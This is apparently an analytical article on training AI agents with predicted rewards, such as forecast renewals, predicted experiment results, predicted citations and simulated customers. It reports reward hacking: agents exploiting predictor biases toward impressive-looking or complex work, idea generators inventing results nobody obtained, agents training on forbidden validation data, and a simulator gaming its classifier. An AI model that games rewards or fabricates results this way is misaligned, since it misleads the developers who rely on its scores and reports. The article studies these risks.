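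The claim of parity appeared in July in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compares AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Dominus (2026) examined the benchmark's market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527), he found that none had reliably beaten that price.

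The company's question is also harder to forecast because it is conditional: will the customer stay if the agent sends this reply? Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In late 2026, experts thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

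### The same predictor on a new policy's work

A predictor's calibration depends on the cases it is applied to. Suppose the renewal predictor reads only the reply and gives a 0.8 probability that the customer will stay whenever the reply is warm and mentions a refund. With the old agent, 90% of these replies came with a real refund, and 85% of those customers stayed. The other 10% came with no refund, and 35% of those customers stayed. Overall, 80% stayed, so the predictor was perfectly calibrated on these replies. If a newly trained agent sends the same replies but issues the refund only half the time, 60% of customers will stay, while the predictor will still give 0.8.

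Predictors can become miscalibrated when applied to new tasks or robots, even if they still rank outcomes well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro ranked answers as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a predictor from simulated tasks to a different robot, the ranking failed too, with an AUROC of 0.54. The Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 obtained by always predicting 0.5. These tests changed the task or the robot rather than the policy, so they are only indirect evidence of how a predictor would perform after a policy change.

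None of the four studies of agents trained a policy to raise its forecasts and then measured their calibration again. Hathidara came closest, but he kept training his agent's confidence on observed outcomes, and the agent's success rate in ALFWorld stayed at about 20%. Mammen and colleagues' probe has a further weakness, because training the agent changes the activations the probe reads. Training a support agent on renewal forecasts is meant to change its behavior, so a company that does this would need to measure calibration again on the new agent's conversations and wait 90 days for the first results.

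## Predicted experiment results as reward for research agents

A research agent writes a program to test an idea, runs it and uses the result to decide what to try next. In machine learning, running the program usually means training a model and scoring it. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) point out that the compute needed to write programs grows much more slowly than the compute needed to run them. A language model can write many programs at once on the same processors, so writing one more takes almost no extra compute. But each program needs its own isolated environment and its own graphics processor (GPU) for as long as it runs. In their training set-up, one update uses 64 rollouts of up to four programs each, and each program can run for 20 minutes, so an update can take 85 GPU-hours.

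*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew on 2,653 experiments with language models, which took an average of 65 hours each on an H100 GPU. Those that used reinforcement learning to improve a coding model averaged 407 hours. A predictor that estimates the result from a description of the proposed experiment could supply a reward in seconds.

### How well results can be predicted

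Four groups of researchers have tested such predictors, each on a different kind of result.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could read descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and predict which would do better on more benchmarks. The correct answers came from the results tables of published papers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

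Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, compared complete programs that AI agents had written for 26 Kaggle competitions, public contests in which people train models on a shared dataset. They trained a 9-billion-parameter predictor, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs with known test scores. It takes the task, a report on the data and two programs as input, and returns the probability that each program will score higher than the other.

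In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict what a program would print when it ran, including error messages, training logs and the score on validation data. They trained it on the records of 497,056 programs, most of which had crashed or run out of time.

Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change would improve a system, with or without the results of earlier experiments in its prompt. They did not train any models. They measured success by the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

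| Test | Simple baseline | Language model without past results | With past results | Overlap with training or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: 1,585 pairs of ideas | 25–50% by guessing | 51.9% | 77% | Newer ideas |
| Lee and colleagues: 12,438 pairs of programs | 50% by guessing | 54.5% | 79.4% | Same tasks, some of the same programs |
| The same, 501 pairs with both programs new | 50% by guessing | 48.1% | 71.5% | Same tasks |
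| Ko and colleagues: output of 1,700 programs | 28.0% by copying the output of a similar program | 41.1% | 77.9% | Same tasks, new programs |
| The same, on three excluded tasks | – | 42.1% | 53.3% | New tasks |
| Wang and colleagues: records from the same research setting | 0.60 by regression | 0.51 | 0.77 | Same setting, new changes |
| The same, records from other settings | 0.36 by regression | 0.63 | 0.73 | New setting, new changes |

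The first row has two guessing levels because Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted the pair as wrong if the model's answer changed. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping that answer would score 50%. A model that scores 51.9% may predict results better than its score suggests but answer inconsistently.

Past results helped in every test, while more reasoning helped much less. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Keeping the lowest effort but adding records of past results raised it to 0.89. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct answers. The model's accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it was fine-tuned on the answers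 alone.

The newest models do better than the near-chance results of 2025. Opus 5 ranked experiments fairly well without records, and better than simple regression from other settings did. In one setting that already used Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, a regression based on the most similar experiments predicted that a change involving Muon would help, because similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings. The change made the model worse, by almost exactly the amount Opus 5 had predicted without records.

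Wen and colleagues also compared their system with people on 45 pairs from language-processing research. The majority view of five experts was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. On unpublished ideas, some of them generated by AI, the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of these 33 pairs consisted of a new idea and an existing method, and Wen and colleagues don't report how often the existing method won. If most of the new ideas lost, always choosing the existing method would also have done well.

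Some of the accuracy in the table comes from recognising the task, which doesn't help in group-relative training. MLE-World's predicted validation score was within 5% of the true score for 78.1% of programs, but a baseline using only the typical results for each task reached 55.2%. Reading a program also can't reveal everything about how it will run. MLE-World predicted every syntax error, which is visible in the code, and was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

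An agent in training could exploit a predictor's biases. Wen and colleagues examined 289 features that their system might be biased towards. When the better idea showed more of a feature, the system was right 81.3% of the time on average, compared with 68.5% otherwise. The features with the largest gaps included complexity and specialisation. They suggest using the system as a reward, but an agent might then learn to propose complicated, specialised ideas whether or not they work.

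Choosing experiments well is a related skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight new research problems and let them propose experiments, which a separate model carried out. It compared the computing time each model needed to reach a given score with the time needed by the best human expert on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model received each result before proposing the next experiment, so its success may be due as much to learning from results as to predicting them.

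### Why a predicted run adds no evidence

MLE-World predicts a whole run, and a separate step then chooses between programs, whereas ForeCritic chooses between them directly. Lee and colleagues prove that predicting the run first can't improve on the best direct choice from the same inputs.

Suppose the task description and the code of two programs, taken together, give program A a 0.7 chance of scoring higher. A selector might first write out an imagined training log for each program. It can base those logs only on the description and the code, so they contain no news about the real runs. If the selector picks A with probability π, its accuracy is

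0.7π + 0.3(1 − π).

This is highest, at 0.7, when the selector always picks A. If the imagined logs lead it to pick B one time in ten, accuracy falls to 0.66. In general, with ηₖ as the chance that program k wins given the inputs and πₖ as the chance that the selector picks it,

accuracy = average of Σ πₖηₖ ≤ average of the largest ηₖ.

A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning can approach this ceiling but never exceed it. Running a program on a small part of the data can exceed it because the run produces new evidence. Adding relevant records to the prompt can raise the ceiling itself by giving the selector more information.

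The theorem compares ways of deciding, but real models may fall well short of the best decision their inputs allow, so a developer can't use it to predict which method will work better in practice. An imagined log might help a model that falls short. Ko and colleagues gave a language model four candidate programs and asked it to combine them into a new one. With MLE-World's predicted outputs in the prompt, the new programs reached an average leaderboard percentile of 20.6, compared with 14.0 from the code alone. The predicted outputs let the model use what MLE-World had learned from half a million earlier runs, though they contained no new evidence about the four programs.

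Lee and colleagues also show why the chance of winning can be a poor reward. Suppose one program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. An agent rewarded for its chance of winning would learn to write the second program.

ForeCritic and MLE-World guide a search through candidate programs, and a real run checks the final choice. ForeCritic made three research agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on ten tasks, with one run per task, and their average scores stayed about the same or improved. When Lee and colleagues used a selector that was right on only 56% of pairs, all three agents scored lower than with their original methods.

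### Training an agent on predicted results

Yang and colleagues used predictions as the reward itself, in a method they call World Model RL. They trained 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3.5 on 45 Kaggle competitions. A solution's true score is its percentile on the competition's leaderboard.

The predictor is the same Qwen3.5 model as the agent, prompted but never trained for the job, so the agent can't improve by copying a stronger model. It checks each program in eight ways for problems such as missing libraries, wrong column names and excessive running time, and judges the quality of the solution. Failed checks cap the predicted score. The predictor also writes the error message the program would produce, and the agent reads it before trying again. In one example, an agent used the literal text "DATA_DIR" as the name of its data folder, and the predictor correctly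 reported that the file didn't exist.

Yang and colleagues describe the predictor's mistakes with the equation

predicted score = true score + bias + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging many predictions for the same rollout. If the true score is 0.40 and the predictions average 0.55, the bias is 0.15. Noise is how much individual predictions vary around that average. A bias shared by every rollout in a group cancels out, so only differences in bias within the group affect the update.

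The researchers then prove a limit on how far the agent can remain from the best possible average score. After T updates,

remaining gap ≤ (1 − γμ/4)^T × initial gap + (32M²/μ) × B² + (4Lγ/μ) × V.

B is the largest bias, V is the variance of the update from one predicted group, and γ is the size of each update. M limits how quickly a rollout's log-probability can change with the model's weights, and L and μ describe how the average score depends on those weights.

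The first term shrinks as training continues. Noise increases V, and smaller updates reduce the last term. But the bias term doesn't contain T or γ, so longer training or smaller updates won't remove it. Halving the bias cuts this term to a quarter. The formula is an upper limit, so an agent trained on biased scores may do better than the formula guarantees.

### Correcting predictions with real runs

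To reduce both errors, Yang and colleagues actually run about 10% of the groups as well as predicting their scores. The real results, called *anchor outcomes*, show how the predictions differ from the truth. This is possible because an experiment takes minutes, so its result arrives during training, whereas a customer's decision on day 90 or a paper's citations would come too late.

Yang and colleagues correct bias using *isotonic regression*, which finds the never-decreasing function that best fits the data. Suppose four programs have predicted scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and true scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method averages their true scores. The four predictions become 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.6. The researchers apply the correction once they have 200 pairs of predicted and true scores, and refit it after every 64 new pairs.

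With this correction, the bias term in the formula shrinks as anchor outcomes accumulate, but the proof assumes that bias depends only on the true score. Suppose two programs both have a true score of 0.40, but the predictor gives 0.70 to one that combines several models in an impressive-looking way and 0.50 to the plainer one. A function that never decreases could correct both predictions to 0.40, but it has to fit all the anchor outcomes at once. If programs with a prediction of 0.70 are usually better than those with 0.50, the impressive-looking program will still have a higher corrected score. The agent can then get more reward by making its programs look impressive.

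To limit the effect of noise, Yang and colleagues give real groups more weight. The best weights are inversely proportional to each kind of group's variance, which gives

weight of a real group = 1 + (current squared error / squared error after the warm-up phase),

where a predicted group has a weight of 1. The squared error is the average squared difference between corrected predictions and true scores. At the end of the warm-up, a real group therefore counts twice as much as a predicted one. With one real group and seven predicted ones, it contributes 22% of the total weight.

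Yang and colleagues argue that if the predictor fails, the rising weight turns the method back into training on real results. But they also cap the weight at 4 for stability, so one real group among eight can never have more than 36% of the total weight. The bias correction also offers some protection. If predictions are unrelated to true scores, the fitted function becomes nearly flat, so all rollouts in a predicted group get about the same reward and the group has little effect. This would not protect against a predictor that recognises easy competitions but can't rank attempts at the same one, because the researchers fit one function to all the anchor outcomes.

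They don't report how accurately the raw predictor ranks programs. The closest figure comes from one run, in which the squared error after correction was about as large as the spread of true scores within a group. Giving every program its group's true average would produce a similar error. The predictor may still rank programs better than that suggests, since some of its error may be shared by the whole group and so not affect the ranking.

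### Results of World Model RL

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 14 competitions from MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle tasks, and on 60 tasks from another collection, DSBench. None of these were in the training set. The table gives average leaderboard percentiles.

| Reward during training | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 9B, MLE-Dojo | 9B, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 17.1 | 9.6 | 23.9 |
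| Real results only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and about 10% real, uncorrected | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| The same, with weighting | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| The same, with bias correction | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| The same, with both | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Predictions alone produced between 56% and 71% of the improvement that came from real results. Adding groups with real results, without correction, helped only a little more. The larger gains came from using the real results to correct the predictions, and the bias correction helped more than the weighting. Since the bias correction never reverses the order of two predictions, it must have helped by changing the differences between rewards or by making some rewards equal.

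With both corrections, training the smaller agent took 286 GPU-hours instead of 883, and training the larger one took 349 instead of 1,174. These savings are more convincing than the higher scores. There is no theoretical reason to expect a better agent from replacing most real results with noisier predictions. Yang and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each test task, but they don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of one to three points could be due to chance.

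The competitions are also old and public, so the training data for Qwen3.5, which both the agent and the predictor use, may include descriptions of winning solutions. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier benchmark, MLE-bench, and MLE-Dojo contains the same competitions and more. The predictor might be less useful on new research problems.

They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm, with a model that estimates progress from camera images as the predictor. The robot succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 38.3% after training on real outcomes alone and 39.2% after training on predictions alone.

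### When every experiment runs for real

Rewarding an agent with observed results doesn't guarantee better research either. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si and colleagues trained a language model to propose research ideas and based its reward on the results of running them. The average reward rose, but the best result did not, because the model converged on simple ideas.

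Reinforcement learning of this kind maximises the average reward, but a researcher often cares about the best result. Suppose one kind of idea always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.9 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The second kind averages only 0.18, so training favours the first. But a researcher who tries ten ideas of the second kind and keeps the best will get 0.9 about 89% of the time.

A perfect predictor would create the same incentive, and anchor outcomes wouldn't reveal a problem because the predictions would match the truth. Yang and colleagues' proof also excludes this kind of failure by assuming that whenever the agent is far from the best average score, the average update still pushes it strongly towards improvement. An agent that proposes the same simple idea every time gets nearly equal rewards within each group, so it stops learning even if better ideas exist.

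Ko and colleagues tried to counter a similar tendency in search. They added a bonus to the predicted scores of programs whose results were uncertain, so that their agent wouldn't always choose the program with the highest predicted score. The average percentile was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it. They tested the bonus only for choosing which programs to run, not as a reward in training.

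The score from a real run may also differ from the outcome the developer wants. Agents usually see a program's score on validation data, while the final grade depends on separate test data. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the program with the better validation score also had the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. ForeCritic picked the better of two new programs about as often without running either, though it was tested on a different set of pairs.

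Agents can also obtain a real score by breaking the rules. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to audit every run in TasteVal, then checked each flagged submission by hand. In a third of the invalid submissions, the program had trained on the validation data, which the rules of every task forbid. The audit found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models.

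## Predicted citations as reward for proposing research ideas

Finding out whether a research idea is valuable can take years, because someone has to carry it out and publish the results, and other researchers then have to build on them. The usual measure of this uptake is the paper's number of *citations*, or references in later papers. Two groups of researchers have trained models to predict citations and used the predictions to reward a language model for proposing ideas.

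### Predicting which papers researchers will cite

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, started from 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date to control for field and age. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

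They then trained language models to read two titles and abstracts, reason in text, and pick the paper with more citations. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is observed rather than predicted, because the citations already exist. In the tests below, a model had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation.

| Test | 4B, untrained | 4B, trained | 30B, untrained | 30B, trained |
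|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same period as the training data | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training. The second test matters more for forecasting because all its papers appeared after the training data ended. The judges don't depend only on famous names or popular fields, since training still added 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers came from the same computer scientist or covered very similar topics.

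The pairs in the first two tests were easy, however, because the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and usually at least 32 more. Ideas that one model proposes in response to one request are likely to be much closer in quality. Tong and colleagues also define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years, but the 83.1% describes forecasts of early citations. They counted citations for the 2025 papers in July 2026, less than 19 months after the oldest of them appeared.

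### A tournament between ideas

The idea generator, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. During training it drafted eight ideas for each paper, and the 4-billion-parameter judge compared every pair, which takes 28 comparisons. Then

reward of an idea = number of other ideas it beats / (size of the group − 1).

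An idea that beats five of the other seven in its group earns 0.71. The best of eight poor ideas earns as much as the best of eight good ones. The rewards in a group always average 0.5, so the average can't show whether the ideas are getting better.

A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a win, a problem Lee and colleagues pointed out for competing programs. An accurate judge will pick an idea that always gets 20 citations over one that gets 1,000 one time in ten and 5 otherwise, though the second averages 104.5. Tong and colleagues want ideas with high expected citations, but their reward can train the generator to avoid ideas with a small chance of many citations.

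In a test of the generator, the trained and untrained versions of the same model each proposed an idea for each of 200 papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which idea would get more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on 200 papers published later. It also won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training.

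Most of this improvement didn't depend on citation data. Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a 4-billion-parameter judge that hadn't been trained on it, and the resulting generator won 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. Since a 50% win rate would mean no improvement, an ordinary language model's predictions of what would be cited account for well over half of the gain.

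### Taking the results out of the description

An abstract usually reports results, which an idea doesn't yet have. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticise Tong and colleagues on this point in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*. A judge that compares the abstracts of unrelated papers can rely on how the results are phrased or how popular the topics are, without assessing the ideas.

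Scientific Thinker's output gives some support to this criticism. One of its sample abstracts claims that tests in mathematics, coding and science confirmed the benefits of a method that nobody had built. Training didn't introduce this behavior, since the untrained model also invented results in its abstract for the same paper, and the prompt asks for something like a typical abstract. But the judge was trained on abstracts in which such claims usually described real experiments.

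Kale and colleagues had a language model extract a research goal and a description of the idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, leaving out the results. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year: up to 0.32, then below 5, below 15, below 40, and 40 or more. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict a paper's level from its goal and idea.

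The smaller model predicted the exact level for 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. GPT-5 had no training on these levels, which gave the smaller model an advantage. But the smaller model also ranked the papers better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76 against GPT-5's 0.40, so it had learned more than the boundaries between levels.

The new design only partly answers the criticism. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data contain no competing ideas for the same goal. A simple classifier given only the words of the goal was right 34.5% of the time, and adding the words of the idea raised this to just 36.2%. Kale and colleagues don't report how accurate their larger model is when given only the goal. Accuracy that comes from the goal, like accuracy that comes from recognising easy tasks, doesn't help group-relative training, which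 compares ideas for the same goal.

They also split the papers at random within each year and citation level, instead of by date. The model could therefore learn from 2023 papers which topics had become popular and use that to predict citations for 2018 papers. A forecaster working in 2018 wouldn't have had this information.

They first trained the generator to imitate published ideas, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that rose from 0 to 5 with the predicted level. Three OpenAI models compared the generated ideas with the published ones for 7,472 research goals. The table shows how often they judged a generated idea "impactful", which their instructions defined as comparable to or better than the published idea.

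| Evaluator | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority of the three | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the final generator, but they disagreed widely about how good its ideas were. GPT-5.1, the newest evaluator, rejected four fifths of the ideas. Claims about results had also returned. In a sample idea for detecting fake faces, the generator wrote that its method reached "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although the prompt forbade such claims and nobody had run the method. One sample isn't enough to tell how common such claims are.

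### What the reported gains measure

Neither group carried out any of the generated ideas or checked whether any were later cited. Their gains show that other language models predict more impact for the trained generators' ideas. This is still some evidence, because the evaluators are different models from the ones that supplied the rewards, so the generators can't just have exploited a quirk of one judge. But language models may share biases toward certain features, such as named components and detailed mechanisms. For example, one of the models voting on Scientific Thinker's ideas praised an idea as "better-branded".

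Tong and colleagues defend their panel of voters by noting that it picked the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But the panel may be less reliable on machine-written plans, because those papers described finished work by people.

A comparison with later research gives reason for doubt. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, gave idea generators only literature from before a cutoff date, matched their ideas to papers published in the following 30 months, and scored the ideas by those papers' citations and venues. Ideas from a generator that searched the literature scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from one that didn't, but a language-model judge found no significant difference between the two. Ideas that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). This may partly reflect the method, since an original idea that nobody else pursued has no later paper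 to match.

Judges can also prefer an untested plan to one that has survived testing. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases, and letting it search for related papers didn't prevent this.

*TIGER* (2026) deals with the effect of polished writing more directly. It rewards ideas for matching a particular researcher's taste, but a separate model first rewrites each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone can't raise the score. It also penalizes ideas that present expected outcomes as established results. The same steps could make a citation predictor less sensitive to persuasive writing, but they wouldn't show whether an idea works.

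### The same ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) tested whether judgments of research ideas still hold after the ideas are tried in experiments. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models, without saying where it came from. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

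Expert reviewers had scored the ideas in an earlier study. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects on the same 1-to-10 scales, also without knowing which ideas were AI-generated.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
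| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four scales. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but with one average score per idea, none of these differences was significant. The clearest finding is the difference in the drops, which was significant on every scale. For example, effectiveness fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. (Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human ideas significantly better after execution on everything except novelty, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.)

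Reviewers who read only the ideas often assumed the experiments would succeed. Once reviewers saw results, they also noticed missing comparisons, weak measurements and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas proposed studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

Overrating all AI ideas equally would cancel out in group-relative training, but the scores given before execution also failed to predict which AI ideas would score higher afterward. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement. With only 24 ideas, none of these is clearly different from zero. Even at 0.17, an idea rated one standard deviation higher for effectiveness would turn out only 0.17 standard deviations better on average.

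The study is limited evidence about current systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and all the ideas were about prompting language models. The study also relied on human reviewers' opinions, and predictors trained on outcomes, such as Wen and colleagues' system, may do better.

Citation predictors have a gap of their own, because they learn only from published papers. An idea that failed and never became a paper is missing from their training data. They therefore estimate how many citations an idea would get if it worked well enough to publish, whereas

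expected citations = chance of a publishable result × citations if published.

Suppose idea A has a 0.2 chance of leading to a paper that gets 100 citations, and idea B has a 0.8 chance of leading to one that gets 40. B is better, with 32 expected citations against 20, but a predictor trained on published papers will score A higher. An agent rewarded by that predictor alone gets no extra reward for proposing ideas that are more likely to work.

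Carrying out some of the ideas would supply the missing information, but it is expensive. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out ideas, or about $2,660 per idea before computing costs, and allowed three months for the work. At that rate, a group of eight ideas would cost more than $21,000. They suggest instead training predictors on past experimental results and using the predictors as the reward. Real results are much cheaper where an agent can run the experiments itself, as in the Kaggle competitions.

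### Citations and review scores as targets

Predicted citations would be an imperfect reward even if the predictions were always right. A citation is an observed event, not just one person's opinion of the work, and it shows that a later author found the paper worth mentioning. However, authors also cite papers to criticise them. Kale and colleagues note that citation counts also depend on, among other things, a field's customs, the authors' institutions and a topic's popularity. They warn that people could use a generator rewarded this way to produce ideas that attract attention instead of ones that are reproducible or benefit society.

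Matching papers by field and date removes some of these influences from the judge's training data, but the generator can bring them back. Scientific Thinker's prompt lets it move to other tasks or fields, so it can choose a more popular topic than the original paper's. Kale and colleagues limit this by giving every idea in a group the same goal.

The target also depends on how old a paper is when its citations are counted. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers get few citations at first. Papers whose influence fades have the opposite problem, because dividing citations by age gives them a high score early and a lower one later. A paper that gets 60 citations in its first three years and none afterwards averages 20 a year at age three, which Kale and colleagues would label high. At age 12 it averages 5 a year, which they would label medium. Their top level also begins at 40 citations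 a year, so the generator gets no more reward for an idea that might get 4,000 than for one that might get 40.

Peer-review scores arrive within months, so a developer could check forecasts of them much sooner than forecasts of citations. The two measures partly agree. Tong and colleagues' larger judge, trained only on citations, picked the submission with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. These were extreme cases, since each pair matched one of a year's best-rated submissions with one of its worst-rated, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale.

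*CycleResearcher* (2024) used predicted reviews as the reward. One model writes research papers, and another, CycleReviewer, scores them by simulating peer review. The writing model trains on those scores over repeated rounds. Its papers approached the quality of human preprints, but that quality was also measured by simulated reviews. Even a correct forecast of a review score predicts only what reviewers will think of the paper. A model that writes the whole paper can influence that opinion in more ways than a model that proposes an idea, including by reporting experiments more favourably than they deserve.

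## Simulated users and customers as a source of reward

A customer's next message depends on what the support agent has just written, so old transcripts can't show how the customer would respond to a new reply. Developers therefore have a second language model play the customer. This *user simulator* receives a goal, such as getting a double charge refunded, and often a profile, such as an impatient long-standing customer. The agent and the simulator exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a length limit. The developer then scores the conversation and uses the score as the reward. Unlike a real customer, a simulated one can receive all four of the agent's drafts.

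### Where the reward comes from

One source of reward is a program that checks whether the agent completed the task. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, uses this kind of check on agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings for simulated customers. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the final database is identical to the one correct result and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. The simulated customer can make the task easier or harder, but the check doesn't predict anyone's reaction.

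An outside judge, usually another language model, can instead read the transcript and score how well the agent served the user. The simulated user can also provide the reward, either by rating the agent or by deciding to buy, stay or leave. These last two kinds of reward predict how a person would react.

Customers' judgments of success can differ greatly from the result of a task check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. These people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. But customers make mistakes too, because they can't look in the database to see whether the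 agent issued the refund it described.

### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot told to play a user. The main alternative is a model fine-tuned on real conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. Many of these fine-tuned simulators are trained on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that chatbots prompted to simulate users conveyed most of the goal they were given but didn't sound like people. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations, even though it needed to fool just one of three classifiers. Most fine-tuned simulators sounded more natural but left out more of the goal.

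Gul and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward a fine-tuned simulator for both. A classifier trained to tell the simulator's messages from real ones supplied the reward for naturalness. When they kept the classifier fixed, the simulator learned within 75 updates to get high scores from it by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the classifier every 25 updates. The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, stayed on task and passed the naturalness test in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

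A profile can make a simulator behave like a particular kind of customer. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds profiles from real conversations. Over several rounds, one model plays the user from a draft profile, and another compares the result with the real conversation and revises the profile.

Transcripts rarely show why people wrote what they did. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a dataset in which people reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the assistant's replies. The simulator learned to write similar private thoughts before each message. Reinforcement learning then taught it 13 behaviours found in real conversations, such as gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. Phan and colleagues froze the simulator before training agents with it, so it didn't adapt to the agents.

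### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou and colleagues also ran their agent with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was. Four models fine-tuned to behave like users or people made it look worse, which the researchers attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

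The simulated customers were easier to help than people in several ways. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short messages, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators often gave a name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. Simulators were also less likely to blame the agent.

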